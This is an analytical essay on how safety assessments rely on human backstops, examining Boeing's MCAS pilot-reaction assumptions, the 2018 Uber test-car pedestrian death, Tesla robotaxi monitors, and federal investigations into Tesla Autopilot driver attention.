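Boeing kept the lower grade. In its internal documents on MCAS, it recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds and rated the failure hazardous if pilots had training to recognize it and worked as a team. It rated a reaction slower than 10 seconds catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing repeated this in six such documents between 2015 and 2018, the last when the aircraft was already carrying passengers.

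At least four Boeing employees who held FAA authority had prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them had told the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record that it had shared the documents. Michael Teal, the project's chief engineer, said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with the committee. He had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

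One slow pilot in a simulator is not enough to estimate how often pilots would respond too late, and a wind-up turn is more demanding than a climb after takeoff. The sessions also took place more than three years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speed. Still, the slow pilot was a professional test pilot taking part in an assessment of failures, and took more than twice the assumed time. After one of the two pilots who tried the task was too slow, Boeing should have tested many more, including ordinary airline pilots, before relying on the typical time. The condition about training also became harder to defend once Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual.

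### Repeated activations

The four-second calculation covers a single MCAS activation. In a June 2016 flight test, a Boeing pilot noticed that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim, and an engineer recommended a closer look. A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up badly out of trim. The Lion Air crash later happened in roughly this way.

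Boeing engineers and pilots met on June 22 and decided that a faulty reading did not require a redesign. They concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would return the aircraft to trim after each. This is true if the pilot fully reverses every movement. Boeing later told the FAA that it had recorded the reasoning in an email summarizing the meeting, not in the formal certification documents.

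The conclusion is false if each correction falls even slightly short. Suppose a pilot always interrupts MCAS after four seconds, then holds the trim switch for three. MCAS has moved the stabilizer 1.08 degrees and the pilot has reversed 0.6, leaving it 0.48 degrees further out of trim. Five seconds later, MCAS starts again. Each cycle lasts 12 seconds, so after five cycles, or one minute, the error reaches 2.4 degrees. That is nearly as far out of trim as a full, uninterrupted activation would leave the stabilizer, even though the pilot met the four-second assumption every time.

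Indonesian investigators later used a 737 MAX simulator to test what happens if a pilot does not trim at all. After two MCAS activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced only the movement of the tail. The pilots had no other symptoms to explain, so a runaway stabilizer was the obvious diagnosis.

In a real flight, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also have set off other warnings. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, would start as the aircraft left the ground. Alerts would appear because the left and right readings for airspeed and altitude disagreed. Each alert has its own checklist, and a crew that believed the stall warning would want to push the nose down. Boeing told the NTSB that it had not simulated the sensor fault because it had studied how pilots respond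 to the stabilizer movement, whatever its cause.

The rest of the assessment did not fill this gap. Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered one worst case, in which one sensor was lost and the other was wrong. Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, because this case was already rated catastrophic. It never examined what a single wrong sensor would do with MCAS installed, though that failure is simpler and presumably more likely. Boeing also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft, which did not have MCAS, about how crews handle false angle-of-attack readings.

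Boeing also expected pilots to see continuous stabilizer movement, as in a simulated runaway, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about nine seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and waited five seconds before moving it again. A pilot who pressed the trim switch and saw the movement stop could reasonably think the trim system was working.

### Three crews with the same fault

The two accident flights and the Lion Air flight just before the first crash allow a rough comparison.

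| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| First automatic movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First response | Trimmed nose up | Trimmed nose up | Trimmed partway, 3 seconds after the movement ended |
| Cutout switches | Off, on again, then off for the rest of the flight | Not used | Off, then apparently on again before the crash |
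| Outcome | Landed | Crashed, 189 dead | Crashed, 157 dead |

None of the three crews stopped the first movement within four seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain made his first trim correction about 12 seconds after the movement started.

The crew that landed countered several stabilizer movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, which confirmed the diagnosis, and he turned it off again. The crew worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and trimmed by hand until landing.

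The crew of flight 610 came close to another solution when they extended the flaps for almost two minutes after the second automatic movement. This disabled MCAS, but they had no way of knowing that. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. They countered it each time, but the last few corrections fell short. For most of those six minutes they kept re-trimming, as Boeing expected in its third assumption, but they didn't diagnose a runaway stabilizer and cut the power to its motor.

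On Ethiopian 302 the captain only partly countered the first movement. He fully countered the second, but some of the error from the first remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them. They had diagnosed the problem correctly, but the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

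Of the five steps in a backstop claim listed in the first section, the main failure was diagnosis on flight 610 and execution on flight 302. Better instructions could help pilots diagnose a problem but still leave them unable to carry out the response.

### The directive of November 2018

On November 7, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to expand the runaway-stabilizer procedure in the flight manual. The expanded version had to describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, such as control forces that grow with each automatic movement. Pilots had to follow the existing procedure, move the cutout switches to off and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

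The directive made pilots more likely to diagnose the failure correctly, and a procedure can reach pilots much sooner than a new design. But MCAS still relied on one sensor and could still activate repeatedly, moving the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The FAA had previously claimed that pilots would recognize the failure, and now claimed that pilots who had read the new text would recognize it and recover. No test of ordinary crews facing all the alerts together supported either claim.

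The Joint Authorities Technical Review identified several reasons why recovery might still fail. The force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand rises with speed and with the size of the trim error, so a crew that cuts power to the electric trim before trimming the nose back up may find the wheel very hard to turn. Standard 737 MAX pilot training covered a runaway stabilizer but did not specifically cover how speed affects the force on the wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force, so pilots could not have discovered the problem there.

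The FAA also had an earlier warning about relying on new procedures. After the 2005 crash of Helios Airways flight 522, another Boeing 737, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin-altitude horn sounded. An FAA inspector in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 later saw the crew leave their masks off when the horn sounded. In 2008, after more reports of crews failing to react properly, the FAA required a briefing before the first flight of each day.

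After finding an unsafe condition, the FAA estimates the risk to the fleet and compares it with a guideline to decide how soon airlines must fix the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure harshly criticized the agency's use of risk analysis after the Lion Air crash, calling it "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Such an estimate must include the chance that crews will fail to carry out the interim procedure. By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The reviewers suggested that after a fatal crash the FAA should cut the risk it tolerates to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual level.

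The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash.

### Would better pilots have coped?

Some evidence suggests that these accidents were partly failures of airmanship. Pilots could stop MCAS at any time with the trim switches and disable it for good with the cutout switches. One crew did so and landed, without knowing that MCAS existed. The crew of flight 610 had more than six minutes after the last flap retraction to try the same thing, far longer than the assumed four seconds. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after the directive, and if they turned the trim motor back on, they went against its clearest instruction.

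Training standards also differ between countries. US airline pilots must hold an airline transport licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, while some other countries let co-pilots fly with a commercial licence. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but the first officer of flight 302 had gone straight to the new model. More experienced crews might well have been less likely to crash.

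Boeing assumed that trained crews in general would respond correctly, not just that a good crew probably would, and it sold the aircraft to airlines around the world whose pilots had very different amounts of experience. If the aircraft needed better pilots than its customers had, Boeing should have said so in the safety assessment or changed the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA pilots who evaluated the aircraft's training were representative of the pilots who would fly it.

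The crew that landed also provides only limited support for Boeing's assumption. They noticed the problem only after several activations, whereas Boeing assumed that pilots would start the runaway-stabilizer procedure during the first. They survived because they had more time than the assessment assumed they would need. This suggests that crews did not always have to respond within four seconds, but it does not show that they respond that quickly.

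Skill does not seem to protect pilots fully either. Boeing's test pilot responded slowly despite being a professional in a session about failures. The NTSB compared the two accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages on an Airbus did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked their airspeed sensors. Although the aircraft and the fault were different, the comparison suggests that multiple alerts can confuse crews at other airlines too.

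Even much more skilled crews would not have made this safety assessment sound. If better training had cut the crews' miss rate to 1 in 20, it would have saved many lives compared with a rate of 1 in 2, but the rate would still have been 500 times the 1 in 10,000 allowed in the first section's example.

### The redesign of MCAS

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refueling tanker, which it developed from its 767 airliner. That version uses at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can deactivate it just by pulling back on the column.

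The redesigned 737 MAX software has similar protections. It compares the two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree substantially. It activates MCAS only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it limits the movement so that pilots can always hold the nose up with the column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to practice in a simulator first. The agency has changed its rules on safety assessments since the accidents.

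Each software change reduces what the pilot has to do. With two sensors, a single false reading should no longer set off MCAS. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, the pilot has to counter one movement instead of 20, and can do so by pulling back on the column without knowing what has failed. The new design still relies on the pilot in that case, but only to fly the aircraft. Similarly, the symptom-based procedures adopted after Three Mile Island let operators protect the core before they had found the leak.

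## Uber's 2018 test-car death: an attentive safety driver assumed

Boeing's redesign of MCAS left pilots with less to do when a sensor fails. Uber had done the opposite before its fatal 2018 crash, relying more heavily on a single safety driver while removing other protections from its test cars.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data, in-car video and phone records.

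Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and the software, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. As a backstop, the company assumed that an attentive safety driver would recognize a hazard and take control in time.

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path or action | Safety driver |
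|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and traveling along the next lane | Looking down |
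| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
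| 0.02 | | | Turns the wheel |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly by then, mostly because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection.

The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, and predicted her path from the new classification alone. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were, so until the last 1.5 seconds before the crash, it did not predict that she would be in front of the car.

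Uber's software also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators they routinely encountered them.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software had limits on how hard it could brake. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held back braking for one second, without alerting the safety driver, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. After that second, it did one of two things:

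- If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The second rule applied in Tempe. By a rough calculation, a car braking at Uber's limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit the woman at a little under 20 mph, if the brakes had reached that force immediately. At that speed, she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

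Uber held back braking because it feared false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents it had recorded since September 2016. But Uber made the safety driver the "primary countermeasure" in emergencies, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and the software did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to react.

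### The protections Uber had removed

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

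Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle over 20 runs. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the woman in 17 runs, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also meant for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the warning would have sounded. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

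Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. Until the fall of 2017, that employee sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and had the safety driver do both jobs, which allowed the company to put more cars on the road. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had started in the passenger seat and began training to work alone in October 2017.

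The second employee's main job was to take notes, but that person could also have spotted a hazard or noticed the driver watching a phone. The NTSB considered the removal of the second employee even more significant because Uber had already weakened the technical protections. The software could delay braking because a safety driver was there, and nothing else in the car would act if she didn't.

### What the safety driver was doing

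The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

Her longest glance, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time.

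The safety driver told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Investigators found no sign that she was tired or impaired. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

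A camera in the car recorded the driver on every trip, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her before the crash. Managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the company's phone rule. Uber retrained nine and fired the other nine.

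Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong, so nobody can work out what share of its safety drivers used their phones. But it knew that some of them were not watching the road, and it removed the second employee from its cars during those months. Boeing similarly kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds, even after one of its own test pilots took more than 10.

### Two findings about attention

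The NTSB found that an attentive safety driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. It also found that the driver's prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. Both findings can be true, even though the first might seem to blame the driver and the second to excuse her. The first is about what a person can do while paying attention, and the second is about how likely someone in this job is to be paying attention.

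To estimate how long a driver had to start braking, investigators assumed that the driver might not have noticed the woman until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before the crash and 243 feet from the site. The car would have stopped in time if the driver had started braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. If the driver had noticed her when the radar detected her, the driver would have had about 3.5 seconds. Streetlights made her visible, and nothing blocked the view.

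This estimate may be slightly generous, because it describes an attentive driver, and a safety driver must also decide whether to intervene. Someone driving an ordinary car brakes when they see a person in the road, but a safety driver knows that the car usually brakes by itself, and Uber expected its safety drivers to step in only if a collision was imminent. A safety driver who waits one second to see whether the car will slow down uses a quarter to half of the available time.

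A safety assessment needs both parts of the answer:

miss rate = 1 − (share of time attentive × chance that an attentive person acts in time).

The driver was not looking down for 66 percent of this trip. If a safety driver is attentive for that share of the time, and prevents 95 percent of collisions while attentive but none otherwise, the driver will fail to prevent 1 − 0.66 × 0.95, or about 37 percent, of collisions. Preventing every collision while attentive would lower that only to 34 percent. The real rate could be lower, because a driver who glances down briefly often still has time to react, or higher, because a driver following a television show may not take in the road even while facing it.

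Uber trained its safety drivers in emergency maneuvers and spotting pedestrians, which mainly improved the chance that an attentive driver would act in time and did much less to keep drivers attentive. Uber could have measured their attention from the video it was already recording.

Research on complacency does not show that most safety drivers would watch television, as the NTSB's word "typical" might suggest. The show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so long, dull monitoring that evening could not have led the driver to turn it on. She may have become complacent over her earlier trips or decided to ignore the rule. Either way, a safety assessment has to allow for such behavior, and Uber already had 18 examples of it.

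### Who should take the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later brought a criminal case against the safety driver, but not against Uber.

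The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

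Her argument fits Uber's decisions well. The safety driver did not choose to switch off Volvo's braking, hold back Uber's own braking or work alone. If people see the crash mainly as one employee's misconduct, they may pay little attention to Uber's choices, and other companies may repeat them.

The argument is weaker when applied to the driver's own conduct. She could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. The rule against phones was clear, and watching the road was the main thing Uber paid her to do. The software did not force her to start a television show. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed out in a separate statement that she knew the rule. He also called the crash predictable and criticized Uber for not checking its camera footage.

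It seems fair to hold both the driver and Uber responsible. Punishing the driver may deter some other drivers from using their phones, but as at Three Mile Island, a safety assessment depends on what the next person in the job will do.

### What Uber and the states changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Several of its changes made the car less dependent on the driver:

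- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on. Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so the original conflict was solvable.
- Uber's software no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if it could only reduce the force of an impact.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for jaywalking.

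When Uber ran its revised software on data from the crash, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation of an event it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different hazard.

Uber also put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber could use these records to estimate how often its safety drivers looked away, but not how often they would miss a real hazard.

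At the NTSB's hearing on the crash, chairman Robert Sumwalt urged other developers to introduce formal safety management too. "You do not have to have the crash first," he said, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*.

Regulators had also relied on the safety driver. An Arizona order issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that the cars could reach a safe state if the software failed. Companies that kept a safety driver in the car did not have to submit anything. Arizona had not changed this by November 2019, when the NTSB recommended that the state require companies to explain how they would manage inattentive drivers.

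Pennsylvania went further in its July 2018 guidance, asking companies how they would deal with tired or inattentive safety drivers. For tests above 25 mph, it called for either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a driver working alone. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and in late 2019 all used two people.

In 2015, the engineering standards organization SAE International published guidelines on training and supervising safety drivers, but the guidelines set no performance criteria or test procedures. None of the state conditions that the NTSB described required a company to measure how often its safety drivers missed a hazard.

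### Human monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). These observers supervise a commercial service, unlike the drivers of privately owned Teslas, who supervise their own cars.

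By January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, at least two of which caused injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Several happened at very low speed. In one, a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Involved In 14 Crash Incidents Since Launch*. The total reached 17 in data through mid-May 2026, including a crash in which a pickup truck hit a robotaxi stopped at a stop sign.

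Tesla's remote operators can also drive the cars, and they were in control in at least two of the Austin crashes. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. A monitor was in the car both times, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. As at Three Mile Island, the people meant to correct a problem made it worse, and a safety assessment has to include that risk.

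The crash reports are not enough to calculate the monitors' miss rate, because they omit the collisions that monitors prevented. They also include crashes that a monitor could hardly have prevented, such as the one at the stop sign.

Tesla began offering some rides without monitors in January 2026. Its newer Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board could take over the driving, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. Cybercabs were involved in eight crashes in their first two months of service, Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Without the miles driven and the cause of each crash, that count cannot show whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous.

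## Tesla Autopilot: what investigators found about driver attention

Tesla owners who turn on Autopilot take on much the same task as Uber's safety driver, but nobody trains or supervises them. She had weeks of training and an employer who could fire her for using her phone.

Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road, know the system's limits and take over whenever necessary. This backstop claim is very broad because the driver has to catch every mistake the system might make, often without warning.

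Two federal agencies have examined how well drivers pay attention while using Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated four Autopilot crashes from between 2016 and 2019. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes before closing its investigation in 2024.

### What a steering wheel can detect

In the cars the NTSB examined, Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring torque, the slight twisting force that hands apply to the steering wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a very light touch may not register, so an attentive driver can get a warning. More dangerously, a driver can read a phone without getting a warning by keeping a hand on the wheel. Drivers could also restart the warning timer by using the turn signal or pressing a button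 on the wheel.

The warnings were slow as well. In March 2018, a car following another on a divided highway at more than 45 mph gave them in this order:

1. After 3 minutes without torque, a message and a flashing light appeared on the instrument panel.
2. After another 15 seconds, a warning sounded.
3. After another 10 seconds, a second warning sounded.
4. After another 5 seconds, the car chimed continuously, turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane.

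At 65 mph, a driver who ignored every warning would travel about 3.8 miles before the car began to stop. Drivers who triggered three audible warnings within an hour lost Autosteer until they restarted the car.

The timing of the warnings depended mostly on how long the driver's hands had been off the wheel and hardly at all on whether a collision was coming. In all four crashes, the critical events took less than 10 seconds, so a driver could let go of the wheel, meet a hazard and crash well before the first warning was due.

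### The four crashes

| Crash | What the Tesla hit | Collision warning | Causes and contributing factors, according to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (driver died) | Side of a truck trailer crossing the highway, at 74 mph | None | Truck driver failed to yield; Tesla driver relied too much on Autopilot; its design let him disengage for long periods |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 (no reported injuries) | Parked fire truck, at 31 mph | 0.49 seconds before impact | Driver was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot; its design allowed this; driver used it against Tesla's guidance |
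| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (driver died) | Barrier between a highway and an exit, at 71 mph | None | Autopilot steered out of the lane; driver was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot; its monitoring was ineffective |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 (driver died) | Side of a truck trailer crossing the highway, at 68 mph | None | Truck driver failed to yield; Tesla driver relied too much on Autopilot; Tesla did not limit where it worked, and NHTSA did not check for such limits |

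Autopilot was on for 37 of the last 41 minutes before the Williston crash, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, Automotive Fleet reported. That is about 1 percent of the time. The car gave seven visual warnings, and six of them led to a chime. A brief touch of the wheel was enough to clear them, according to an account quoted by CleanTechnica (2017). Investigators estimated that the truck would have been visible for at least seven seconds.

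The Mountain View driver had Autopilot on for more than three-quarters of his 28-minute trip, including the last 19 minutes. The car detected torque on the steering wheel for about 66 percent of that time, nearly 60 times the Williston driver's share. It gave two visual warnings, one followed by an audible warning, but none in the last 15 minutes. Judged by torque, he was far more attentive than the Williston driver, but he too did nothing to avoid the crash.

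He also knew about the fault that led to the fatal crash. Four days before it, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same interchange. The car's logs show two earlier mornings when Autosteer turned left, apparently near that spot. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds.

Autosteer turned the Tesla left 5.9 seconds before impact. The car ahead was soon out of its path, so the Tesla sped up from 62 to 71 mph toward the barrier. The driver neither braked nor steered. A game was open on his phone, and his data use was consistent with playing it, though the NTSB could not establish whether he was holding the phone.

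The same person caught what was probably the same failure twice and missed it the third time, even though he knew that Autopilot made this mistake and had almost three times as long to respond as he had needed before. Two seconds is a fair estimate of his response time when he was paying attention, but a safety assessment that used it for every trip would have wrongly predicted that he would respond in time on this one.

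A metal cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed some of the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it. That car's driver had hit the cushion at more than 75 mph and survived. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the state had repaired the cushion.

### What the NTSB asked for

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit partial automation to the conditions it was designed for and find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. The other five replied, but Tesla did not officially respond. In 2020, the NTSB classified Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

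Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways with a center divider and no cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on wherever the car detected lane markings. The company told investigators that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. The Delray Beach crash happened on a road with more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles.

NHTSA also declined to check whether carmakers limited their systems in this way, saying it would act if it saw a pattern of defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur, and suggested that earlier action might have prevented the Delray Beach crash. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot, help develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then make those standards mandatory.

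Tesla shortened the delay before its warnings. By 2020, a driver at 90 mph got a visual warning after 10 seconds without applying torque to the steering wheel, during which the car travelled a quarter of a mile. At 25 mph, the delay was 60 seconds. Both delays were probably still too long to prevent most crashes, since NHTSA had found that drivers usually have less than three seconds to notice a hazard and respond.

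### The review of 956 crashes

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and in January 2017 found no safety defect, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Autopilot Alerted Driver to Retake Wheel Seven Times* (2017). The agency opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the findings.

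The agency set aside 377 of the 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or played no part, or there was too little information. This sorting matters because Autopilot often appears in early accounts of crashes it did not cause. In a 2026 Texas case, a driver crashed into a house and killed a woman after pressing the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

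In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to respond. NHTSA also looked at how drivers responded in 135 crashes and found that in 82 percent, they either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

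Like the robotaxi crash reports, these figures cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because they leave out the drivers who braked in time. The visibility figures are more informative, because they show that many drivers, like the operators at Three Mile Island, failed even though they had enough time to respond.

NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". Checking for torque on the steering wheel may have kept some other drivers attentive, but a driver could pass the check without watching the road.

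The investigation also found 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have turned off Autosteer without realizing it, by moving the wheel too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. None of the NTSB's four crashes had involved this problem. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer turned off. Drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to show they were there, but if they turned it a bit too much, the car stopped steering itself. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically.

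NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier in the industry because it combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot", which could lead people to trust the car too much. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do (Washington Times, 2024).

### The recall

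NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and on December 12 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering all the models it had equipped with Autopilot. In its filing, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs, and it suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update fell short of the NTSB's 2017 recommendation because drivers could still use the system on roads it was not designed for.

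NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall update worked. One concern, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, was that part of the remedy was optional and drivers could easily reverse it. A protection against inattention is unlikely to work well if the least attentive drivers can switch it off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a May 6 letter to Tesla, set out the history of the recall and told the company about the new inquiry.

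### Tesla's defense and its crash rates

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. The owner's manual for the car that crashed in Mountain View contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and every time drivers turned the system on, they got a message to keep their hands on the wheel. The company told the NTSB that drivers could safely use Autopilot even on roads without a center divider if they paid attention and were ready to take over.

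That is probably true of many situations, but it assumes what is in dispute. The law also requires drivers to pay attention, and California bans holding and using a phone while driving. These duties help a court decide who should pay for a crash, but they are poor evidence of how often drivers will watch the road.

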